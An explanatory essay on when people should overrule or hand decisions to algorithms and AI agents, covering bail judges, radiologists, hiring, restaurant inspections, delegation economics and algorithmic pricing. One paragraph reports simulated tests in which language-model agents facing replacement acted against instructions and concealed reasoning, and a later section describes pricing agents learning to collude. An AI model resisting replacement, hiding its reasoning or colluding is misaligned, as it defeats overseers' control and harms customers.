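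If the supervisor reversed the agent every time her own first opinion differed, the shop would get her accuracy instead of the agent's. A person who is right less often than the system can improve on it only by choosing which disagreements to act on. Private information, meaning facts that the person has and the system lacks, can give her a good reason to overrule it. If the supervisor phones a customer and learns that the courier left the parcel in the rain, she knows something the agent could not have taken into account. She has much less reason to trust her own view over the recommendation if she only looks again at a photo the agent has already processed.

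### Outcomes that nobody sees

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty. If she releases him, the court finds out whether he returns for trial and whether the police arrest him again in the meantime, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. Court records can therefore show whether she was right to overrule an algorithm that recommended detention, but not one that recommended release. A simple count of overrides that went wrong would include the times she was too lenient and miss all the times she was too harsh.

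Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. It affects most attempts to judge overrides. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a health department doesn't know what inspectors would have found in a kitchen they never visited.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets around the problem by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to bail judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can have a machine-learning model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. They know everyone's outcome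 because the model chose only from people the lenient judge had released.

In one simulation, following the model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. But the simulation compared the model with judges who never saw its predictions. It suggests that judges could benefit from an algorithm's advice, but it can't show what they would do with it.

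### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who did have such advice, in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often overrule the recommendation.

A judge may overrule an algorithm because she disagrees with its predictions or because she would rather release more people than it recommends. Angelova and colleagues separate these reasons by holding the release rate constant. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers compare misconduct (missing court or getting arrested again) among those defendants with misconduct among the 80 per cent whom the algorithm scores as safest. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in being more lenient will match it on this test, and she will beat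 it only if she is better at predicting who will misbehave.

The comparison requires an estimate of how all defendants below a given risk score would behave if released, including those whom judges detained. Suppose that judges who release 80 per cent of these defendants see misconduct from 12 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent see it from 13 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimate of 14 per cent. The researchers did this for many scores and judges. The method depends on the pattern continuing beyond the most lenient judge, but the results were similar when the researchers drew the line in other ways, or extended it only as far as that judge and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants.

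On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overruled the system about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges gave much more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, whereas the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent offence, becoming more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues call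 this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would have trouble identifying them in advance. The best judges had about as much experience as the weaker ones and similar political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Barring all judges from overruling the algorithm would reduce misconduct on average, but the court would lose the improvements the best judges make.

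### Hiring managers and restaurant inspectors

Overrides had a similar effect in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, which 15 firms introduced at different times across 131 locations. People hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired without it. Length of stay matters in these jobs because workers who leave early have spent much of their time in paid training.

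The test only made recommendations, so managers could still hire whom they liked. Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but Hoffman and colleagues could still compare managers by how long their hires stayed. Managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner. If they had overruled it because they noticed something valuable about an applicant, their hires should have stayed longer than those of colleagues who followed the test with a similar pool of applicants. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. This evidence is less direct than the evidence on judges, since nobody assigned managers to overrule more or less often, and those who overruled more may have differed in other ways.

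In restaurant inspections, overrides cancelled out much of the benefit of better predictions. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, evaluated a pilot in a restaurant hygiene inspection department. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more elaborate one added Yelp reviews and used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. In theory, the more elaborate algorithm was about 40 per cent more efficient than leaving the choice to inspectors. Inspectors were told which restaurants each algorithm ranked as riskiest, but they could still decide where to go.

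Both algorithms predicted violations much better than the usual method, but the department's decisions did not improve because inspectors often overruled the rankings. Inspectors did this partly to serve the department's other goals. For example, an inspector might reasonably prefer inspecting five restaurants on one street to five scattered across the city. But Kim and colleagues found that the overrides did not substantially advance those goals either.

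The pilot showed inspectors each method's choices, so the department could learn about restaurants the inspectors would not have picked themselves. This reduced the problem of missing outcomes but did not remove it, because the restaurants that inspectors skipped still had no result.

Departing from standard advice isn't always a mistake. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat mostly had no measurable justification, but they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than others to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more.

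### Radiologists who received AI predictions

Field studies can rarely show why overrides went badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that controlled what each person knew. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI used only the X-ray, so the clinical history was available only to the radiologists.

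Outcomes are missing in medicine too. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually order further tests only if they already suspect something. The researchers therefore had five experienced specialists read the X-ray and history of all 324 patients in the study and treated their average judgement as the right answer. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with the panel. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

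The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4 per cent, so they had something to add. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's estimate would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists.

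The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's estimates helped when they confidently ruled out disease and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed the work of those who were already highly confident that disease was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist revises her opinion:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (log of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from her own reading)

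The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the disease than if not. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and her own reading (*d* = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. In the model that fits best, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, and the AI's independent evidence favours disease by four to one. She should raise her estimate to 50 per cent, but with the weights from the experiment she would raise it to only about 30 per cent.

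Giving the AI's estimates too little weight would waste some of their value, but would not by itself make anyone worse off. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI as an independent second opinion when its estimate was based on the same X-ray they had read. If a condition affects 10 per cent of patients and the AI gives one patient a 30 per cent chance of having it, that estimate by itself is a reason for concern. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that usually leads to an AI estimate of 60 per cent, 30 per cent is a reason to worry less. In over a fifth of readings, the AI's estimate was a reason for more concern by itself but less once combined with what the radiologist had seen, or the reverse. In these cases, radiologists were less accurate on average when they saw the estimate.

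Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its estimate, with relatively few going to a radiologist who can. However, 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. The researchers cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists who had a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. That would make sense if using AI well depends on choosing which disagreements with it to act on.

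### People and AI compared with the better of the two

In many other experiments, people and AI systems working together also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The average gap was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* of 0.23).

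This comparison is demanding because the pair has to beat whichever of the two does better alone. If a person gets 70 per cent of cases right, an AI system 85 per cent and the pair 80 per cent, the pair does worse than the AI but better than the person. Some coverage misreports the meta-analysis as showing that combinations do worse than either alone. An employer also needs to know in advance whether the person or the system is better, which may be hard to establish without data on outcomes.

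Within that average, combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is plausibly because someone who knows enough to beat the system is also better at recognising its mistakes. The pattern supports letting people overrule the system on tasks where they outperform it. However, organisations may be most tempted to add a human check when they have just bought a system that outperforms their staff.

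Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating content than at making decisions. In a yes-or-no decision, a person can only accept or reject the AI's answer, whereas with a draft they can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the rest.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015, after experiments in which people avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes, even if it made fewer than a person did. The radiologists' tendency to give the AI's advice too little weight looks similar, but few of them openly distrusted it. In the closing survey, only 16 per cent thought it was inaccurate and 13 per cent thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. People can apparently believe a system is good and still underweight its advice in particular cases.

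People can also follow advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. For example, a judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

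Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before facing re-election. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An organisation whose staff overrule a system less often therefore can't assume that they have learned when to trust it.

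Some people do notice when a system is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff followed the tool's recommendations less often when its score was wrong, though nobody had told them which scores were affected. They also had information from the call itself, which may be how they could tell. This is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but not that they can improve on a system that is working properly, which most of the judges tried and failed to do.

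### What carries over to newer systems

Most of these studies concern prediction tools that are several years old. The city's bail data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The radiology experiment used an algorithm published in 2019. The experiments in the meta-analysis came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate capable language models. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to generative AI.

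Two experiments with newer systems, Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 hiring experiment and Anthropic's 2026 farm trial, did not measure whether people improved on an agent by overruling it. The farm trial does suggest that people may overrule modern agents too rarely, whereas they overruled older tools too often. Radiologists who saw only a probability gave it too little weight, but the analysts heard arguments and largely accepted them.

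The arithmetic of disagreements applies to any system, but the information that only the person has can change. The radiologists knew more than the AI because privacy rules and practical obstacles made clinical histories hard to include in its training data. A current model can read those histories if the hospital gives it access, which leaves the radiologist with less to add. Similarly, the refund agent's supervisor would lose part of her advantage if the shop connected the agent to the courier's delivery records.

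People can also tell an agent what they know and ask it to reconsider. A bail algorithm's score stays the same whatever the judge has noticed, but a supervisor can tell the refund agent about the parcel left in the rain. This exchange is more like working on a draft together than accepting or rejecting a verdict, so the meta-analysis gives some reason to expect better results. Users' ability to correct Claude in chat may partly explain why it appears to succeed on much longer tasks there than through the API.

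An organisation that runs its own agent can reduce the problem of missing outcomes, though not remove it. The shop could thoroughly investigate a random sample of the claims on which the supervisor and the agent disagreed, whatever she decided. This would take time, because a small sample would show little. If she was right in 12 of 20 disagreements, that would be weak evidence of skill, since someone guessing would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. If she was right in 120 of 200, the evidence would be much stronger, since someone guessing would do at least as well less than 1 per cent of the time.

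## When does it pay to hand over decision authority?

Handing a decision to an agent is worthwhile when the burden of checking the agent outweighs the harm from the mistakes a check would prevent. Often it is best to check only a minority of cases, where a mistake is more likely or more harmful. Economic models add two complications. People may put less effort into decisions they expect a machine to settle, and nobody can write down everything they want an agent to take into account.

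### The cost of a review

Suppose the refund agent decides a share *p* of large claims wrongly, at a loss of *L* each time. A review costs *c*. The supervisor catches a share *d* of the agent's mistakes, but she also wrongly reverses a share *f* of its correct decisions, and each of those reversals costs *L* too. If the shop delegates fully, its expected cost per claim is:

cost of delegation = *pL*

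If she reviews every claim, the shop pays for her time, the mistakes she misses and the mistakes she introduces:

cost of full review = *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fL*

Delegation is cheaper when the first cost is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

*c* > [*pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*]*L*

The bracket is the share of claims she corrects minus the share she wrongly reverses. If the agent is wrong 4 per cent of the time, a mistake costs £200, a review costs £5, and she catches 70 per cent of mistakes and wrongly reverses 1 per cent of correct decisions, delegation costs £8 a claim. Full review costs £9.32, made up of £5 for the review, £2.40 for the mistakes she misses and £1.92 for the correct decisions she reverses. The shop should let the agent decide, even though her reviews would nearly halve the losses from mistakes. With these numbers, review starts to pay when a mistake costs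 more than about £272. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, presents a model with a similar result, in which people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would make those decisions better.

Higher stakes don't always justify a review, because a reviewer can introduce more mistakes than she fixes. A supervisor who catches 70 per cent of mistakes and spoils 1 per cent of correct decisions does more harm than good whenever the agent's error rate is below about 1.4 per cent, even if her time is free. An organisation that keeps the same reviewers while its agent improves may eventually pass that point without noticing.

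The shop can do better than reviewing every claim or none if it can tell which claims are risky. Suppose a warning flag picks out 20 per cent of claims, and these contain 75 per cent of the agent's mistakes. If the supervisor reviews only the flagged claims, the average cost per claim is £5.14, made up of £1 for her time, £3.80 for the mistakes that remain and £0.34 for the ones she introduces. The agent gets 15 per cent of flagged claims wrong, so reviewing them pays once a mistake costs about £52. It gets 1.25 per cent of the rest wrong, so few that her reviews would make those decisions worse.

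The flag only has to be slightly better than chance. Reviewing the flagged fifth beats full delegation as long as it contains at least about a quarter of the mistakes, and a fifth chosen at random would contain about 20% of them.

The shop currently flags claims over £50 for review. If a wrong decision costs the amount of the claim, and the agent is equally accurate on claims of every size, the numbers above imply a limit of £272 instead. Reviewing a £60 claim would save about £1.10 on average but cost £5. But the true loss may be larger than the claim, for example if a customer who is wrongly refused £60 never shops there again.

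The rule also depends on a known and stable error rate, but the rate could jump overnight if fraudsters discovered that the agent accepts doctored photos. Reviewing a random 2 per cent of claims would add 10p to the average cost and give the shop a chance of noticing the jump, which can be worth paying for even if the reviews rarely correct anything.

### Reviewers who stop looking

The share of mistakes a reviewer catches depends on how carefully she checks, which depends partly on how often the agent is wrong. If the agent gets 4 per cent of its claims wrong and she catches 70 per cent of those mistakes, she finds one in about every 36 claims she reads. If its error rate falls to 1 per cent, she finds one in about every 143, and may reasonably start to skim.

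*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person's choice between accepting an AI's answer and working out her own, which takes effort. She accepts the AI's answer when the likely improvement from doing the work herself isn't worth the effort to her, even if it would be worth it to her employer. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which the firm wants at least as much human effort on each project as the worker chooses to give.

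A more accurate agent can therefore lead to worse decisions. If an agent errs in 4 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors, 1.2 per cent of cases go wrong. If a better agent errs in 3 per cent of cases but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30 per cent of the errors, 2.1 per cent go wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes paying people a bonus for deciding independently. A shop might instead add some known mistakes to the queue and count how many the supervisor finds, which would also measure *d*.

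### Initiative and control

In Aghion and Tirole's formal model of authority, effort depends on who has the right to decide. Suppose the shop's owner employs a buyer to find a new product line. Some of the candidates would lose so much money that neither of them would choose without knowing more. The best line for the shop would earn it *B*, and the buyer's favourite would earn it α*B*, where α is between 0 and 1. The buyer gets a private benefit *b* (less hassle, say, or a better career) from his favourite and β*b* from the one that is best for the shop. The closer α and β are to 1, the more their interests coincide.

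Each of them investigates. The owner learns what every line is worth with probability *E*, and the buyer with probability *e*, at costs *g*P(*E*) and *g*A(*e*) that rise with effort. If the owner keeps formal authority, she picks her own favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts the buyer's proposal. Their expected payoffs are:

owner: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*P(*E*)

buyer: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*A(*e*)

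If she delegates, the buyer picks his own favourite when he is informed and otherwise accepts hers:

owner: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*P(*E*)

buyer: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*A(*e*)

Delegation increases the buyer's initiative. When the owner keeps authority, a little more effort is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him, because his work is wasted whenever she is informed too. When she delegates, it is worth (1 − β*E*)*b*, which is larger unless their interests coincide completely. But the owner loses control, so when both are informed, she gets α*B* instead of *B*. She also investigates less once she has delegated, so the buyer gains real as well as formal authority.

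In Aghion and Tirole's model, more checking discourages the search for good ideas. They contrast this with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and more checking always improves behaviour. An organisation can therefore have good reason to supervise someone's expenses closely and their ideas loosely. Aghion and Tirole also conclude that the principal should keep decisions she is already very well informed about, because she has little to gain from anyone else's initiative on them.

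Their model also allows a middle option called contingent delegation. The agent starts without approval, and the principal can step in later at a cost, which she does only when the loss is large enough to justify it. In the refund example, the agent would pay refunds without approval and the shop would reverse only the serious mistakes. This works if the bank can still recall the money.

The case for delegation is weaker when the agent is an AI system. A trained agent doesn't usually search less thoroughly because someone may reject its proposal, so the owner can have it investigate every product line and still keep the final say. Handing over the decision mainly saves her time and gets it made faster. Aghion and Tirole also find that employees are more willing to take a job if they can settle matters they care about, but this reason for delegating doesn't apply to software.

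The loss of control does carry over to AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that language-model agents have both features that make delegation difficult. They hold information that their supervisor lacks, because each works from its own limited context and reveals its reasoning selectively or not at all. Their goals can also conflict with the supervisor's, as in simulated tests where models that learned they were about to be replaced acted against instructions. The usual remedy for a human employee is a performance bonus, but an AI agent has no use for money, so a firm must rely on training, checks and limits on what the agent can do.

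### When the AI makes the employee work less

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to a firm that has both an AI system and a human employee. The AI takes over the owner's investigation. It has a fixed probability *E* of finding the best line for the shop, at no extra cost, and otherwise finds nothing. The owner decides whether the AI or the buyer gets the final say.

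The buyer's incentives are the same as before. If the AI decides, his effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so he does less the more reliable it is. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". If he has the final say, he works harder, though a good AI still reduces his effort because he can fall back on it.

For example, suppose the best line earns the shop £100 and the buyer's favourite earns £90 (α = 0.9). Let β = 0.2, *b* = 0.8 and the cost of effort be *e*²/2. The buyer's chance of learning what the lines are worth is then 0.8(1 − *E*) if the AI decides and 0.8(1 − 0.2*E*) if he decides.

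| AI's chance of finding the best line | Buyer's chance if the AI decides | Shop's expected profit if the AI decides | Buyer's chance if he decides | Shop's expected profit if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 80% | £72.00 | 80% | £72.00 |
| 30% | 56% | £65.30 | 75% | £75.10 |
| 50% | 40% | £68.00 | 72% | £78.80 |
| 80% | 16% | £82.90 | 67% | £86.70 |
| 95% | 4% | £95.20 | 65% | £91.80 |

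If an AI succeeds half the time, letting it decide is worse than having no AI, because the buyer loses more effort than the AI contributes. The same AI raises profit if the buyer keeps the final say. In this example, the AI should take over only if its success rate reaches about 89 per cent.

Athey and colleagues give a general condition. If *E* is at least α, the AI should always decide. Otherwise it should decide when:

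(1 − *E*)/(1 − *E*/α) ≥ (buyer's effort if he decides)/(buyer's effort if the AI decides)

The model also implies that a firm may want a less reliable AI than it could have, so that its employees keep making an effort. It may also want one that recommends things they dislike, so that they hurry to find an alternative. These results depend on the firm having no better way to motivate people. If it can pay the buyer for finding good product lines, it has less reason to give him authority or to choose a worse AI.

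The AI in the model is also safer to rely on than most real ones, because it either finds the right answer or admits that it has none, whereas a language model may confidently recommend a bad product. Athey and colleagues also consider a biased AI, but everyone in their model knows how reliable it is. A shop that has just installed an agent knows mainly how the agent scored on other people's tasks. Overestimating *E* leads to the mistake with the largest loss in the table, which is giving authority to a mediocre system and losing the effort of a good employee.

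### Objectives that nobody can fully specify

The model assumes that the owner has managed to specify what she wants, since its AI chooses exactly that whenever it succeeds. *Incomplete contracting and AI alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract. In a human contract, custom, law and common sense fill many of the gaps. A removal worker who is paid by the box will still walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to.

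The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop rewards it for closing claims quickly with few complaints afterwards. In one week, twelve customers report that a heater caught fire, and the agent promptly refunds them all. Every decision is correct by the shop's measure, but an employee would also have told someone to stop selling the heater. A reviewer who checks only whether each refund followed the policy would find nothing wrong, so the error rate *p* would not include this expensive failure.

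Agents seem to follow an objective more reliably when someone has expressed it as a number. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had AI models choose between work schedules that differed in hours, income and fatigue. When the models saw a score for each option and their only task was to serve the worker, they chose the highest-scoring option in every run. Their rankings agreed much less with the intended ranking when they had to work from a formula, and hardly at all when they had only the underlying facts. But few principals can score every option, and those who can would have little need for an agent to choose.

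An agent can also do harm while following its instructions perfectly. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight investment decisions for four invented clients. When the specification left out a client's future liabilities, optimising for it faithfully led to two choices that broke the client's liquidity requirement. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the simulation shows how an omission can cause harm but not how often it does.

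Economists usually respond to incomplete contracts by asking who decides when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. Aghion and Tirole's model takes this approach because the parties can't describe the projects in advance and can only agree on who will choose. For an AI agent, this suggests giving it authority over familiar cases and keeping the unfamiliar ones for a person. This is difficult because the agent itself often has to recognise which cases are unfamiliar. A limit that doesn't depend on its judgement, such as a cap on how many refunds it can pay for one product in a week, would have stopped it in the heater case.

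### Which cases to automate

For simple yes-or-no decisions, a firm can work out from data which cases to hand over. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, do this for an AI that gives a calibrated probability, meaning that of the statements it rates 70 per cent likely to be true, 70 per cent are. If the probability is *x*, accepting the AI's verdict is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees *x* gets the answer right. To maximise accuracy, the firm should automate the case when:

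max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

Automating a decision can improve accuracy when people give the AI's verdict too little weight, because they then do worse than the AI would alone. A perfectly rational person would never do worse, since she could always adopt the AI's verdict, so accuracy would be no reason to automate.

The researchers tested this on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 members of an online panel each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material, and saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each one. They earned 35 cents per correct answer, plus a chance at a $20 prize, and could search the web, which the AI could not. When the AI was completely unsure, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. But they were less accurate than the AI when its probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent. In September 2024 the researchers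 used these results to design several arrangements and tested them on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

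Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest made no significant difference, so almost all the benefit of collaboration came from deciding who took which case.

The accuracy comparison leaves out the time people spend. Having people handle the uncertain cases without AI raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over the AI alone. This took 16 seconds per statement, or about 19 minutes of work for each additional correct answer. That might be worthwhile for a newspaper trying to avoid printing a falsehood, but probably not for a website with millions of trivial claims.

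The experiment partly supports the worry that people stop trying. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it was completely uncertain. However, the effect on accuracy was small, and telling people the AI's exact assessment still improved their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40 per cent and people did better with a less precise one. How much less effort people make seems to depend on the task and on what they have to gain.

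The division of work also changes as models improve. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement gave people a much smaller but still substantial share of cases, and its estimated accuracy was barely higher than the AI's alone.

This method suits the refund agent fairly well, because it mostly pays or refuses. It suits a coding agent poorly, because a week of programming involves thousands of choices and no single probability describes whether they were right. Even for refunds, the shop would need past claims with known correct answers to calibrate the agent's confidence, and that record would go out of date when customers or the model changed. The experiment also treated both kinds of error as equally bad, but refusing an honest customer may be much better or worse than paying a dishonest one.

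### Who gains from an agent that works alone

The models discussed so far take the point of view of one organisation. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, ask how AI affects everyone's income. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't handle to more knowledgeable "solvers". Autonomous AI can do the routine work itself and also help with the problems workers can't handle, while non-autonomous AI can only assist a person.

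They find that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, and non-autonomous AI the least knowledgeable. For example, an agent that settles refunds alone competes with the clerks who used to do so, and gives an expert on difficult claims a cheap workforce to supervise. An agent that can only advise lets a clerk handle problems that would otherwise have gone to the expert. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so requiring a person in every decision would protect some workers at a cost to the economy as a whole.

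Models of this kind usually place people and machines on a single scale of knowledge, so any person or machine that can solve a hard problem can also solve the easier ones. The freelance tests showed that current agents don't fit such a scale. An agent may therefore need help with cases that a new clerk would find easy, and the clerk's job may be safer than the model implies. The prediction about output also assumes that someone can use the agents' work without spending too much time checking it.

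### Can competition push firms too far?

Firms often say they must automate because their rivals will. Whether competition rewards reckless delegation depends on who bears the losses from an agent's mistakes. If a shop bears all of them, delegating too much raises its costs, and a more careful rival can undercut it. Competition becomes dangerous when part of the loss falls on someone else.

This example uses the earlier review numbers, except that each mistake costs £400, split equally between the shop and customers who can't tell which shops check their agents. Reviewing a claim costs £5 and prevents £7.36 of expected losses, so it is worth doing overall. But the shop saves only £3.68 of that, so it is £1.32 better off without the review. A shop with comfortable profits might review claims anyway. In a market with thin margins, its costs would be £1.32 a claim higher than its rivals', and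 it might have to stop reviewing or close. Every shop then delegates, and customers are worse off even if the shops pass on the whole saving in lower prices.

If customers could see which shops reviewed their claims, the result would reverse. They would pay up to £3.68 more for a review that adds £1.32 to the shop's costs, and careful shops would win business. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that firms more broadly will gain market power from being able to prove where their output came from, provided that the law assigns liability strictly. It treats human verification effort as the factor that determines whether AI really augments people.

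Rare disasters are harder for a market to deal with, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an agent's decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing £1 million of damage. The expected loss is £100, but a company worth £50,000 can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is £5. It may decide that a £20 safeguard isn't worth buying. Customers can't easily punish the company in advance, since it will probably have a clean record until the disaster happens.

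Competition on speed also favours handing over authority. If rival shops pay refunds within a minute, customers may leave a shop that takes a day to review them. If each delay costs the shop £2 in lost business, a review costs £7 instead of £5, and the loss at which a review becomes worthwhile rises from about £272 to about £380. That higher threshold may fairly reflect what customers want when only the shop and its customers are at risk, but not when the agent's mistakes could hurt people who never chose the faster service.

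Competition can also correct excessive delegation, because a company whose customers can leave has good reason to listen to them. Klarna went back to hiring people after its chief executive decided that service had suffered. That correction took more than a year, even though customers in its business find out within minutes whether an answer helped. Where mistakes take years to appear, as with a bad loan or a software flaw, a careless firm could take a large share of the market before anyone noticed the mistakes.

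## What happens in markets when many people and firms delegate?

A shop may have good reason to let a learning-based agent set its prices, but the effect changes once its rivals do the same, because each agent then learns from prices that other agents set. In simulations, such agents often end up charging well above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. The best field study, of German petrol stations, found higher margins where every station in a small local market seemed to have adopted pricing software. Researchers disagree about why this happens. Nearly all the evidence so far on agents that buy and negotiate comes from theory and simulation.

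### How a pricing agent learns

The best-known simulation is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their agents use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent has a table with a row for every situation *s* and a column for every price *a* it could charge. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the agent updates the one entry it has just used:

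new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest entry in the row for *s*′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's. In the main experiment α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3, and the highest entry in the row for *s*′ is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

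The agent sometimes picks a price at random, because it would never learn about the other prices if it always chose the one with the highest entry. The probability of a random pick shrinks over time. In the main experiment it is about 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million.

### High prices without an agreement

Calvano and colleagues let two of these agents compete, each choosing among 15 prices every period. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each agent's table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. A unit costs 1 to supply. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

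The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters and stopped each one when neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They then measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

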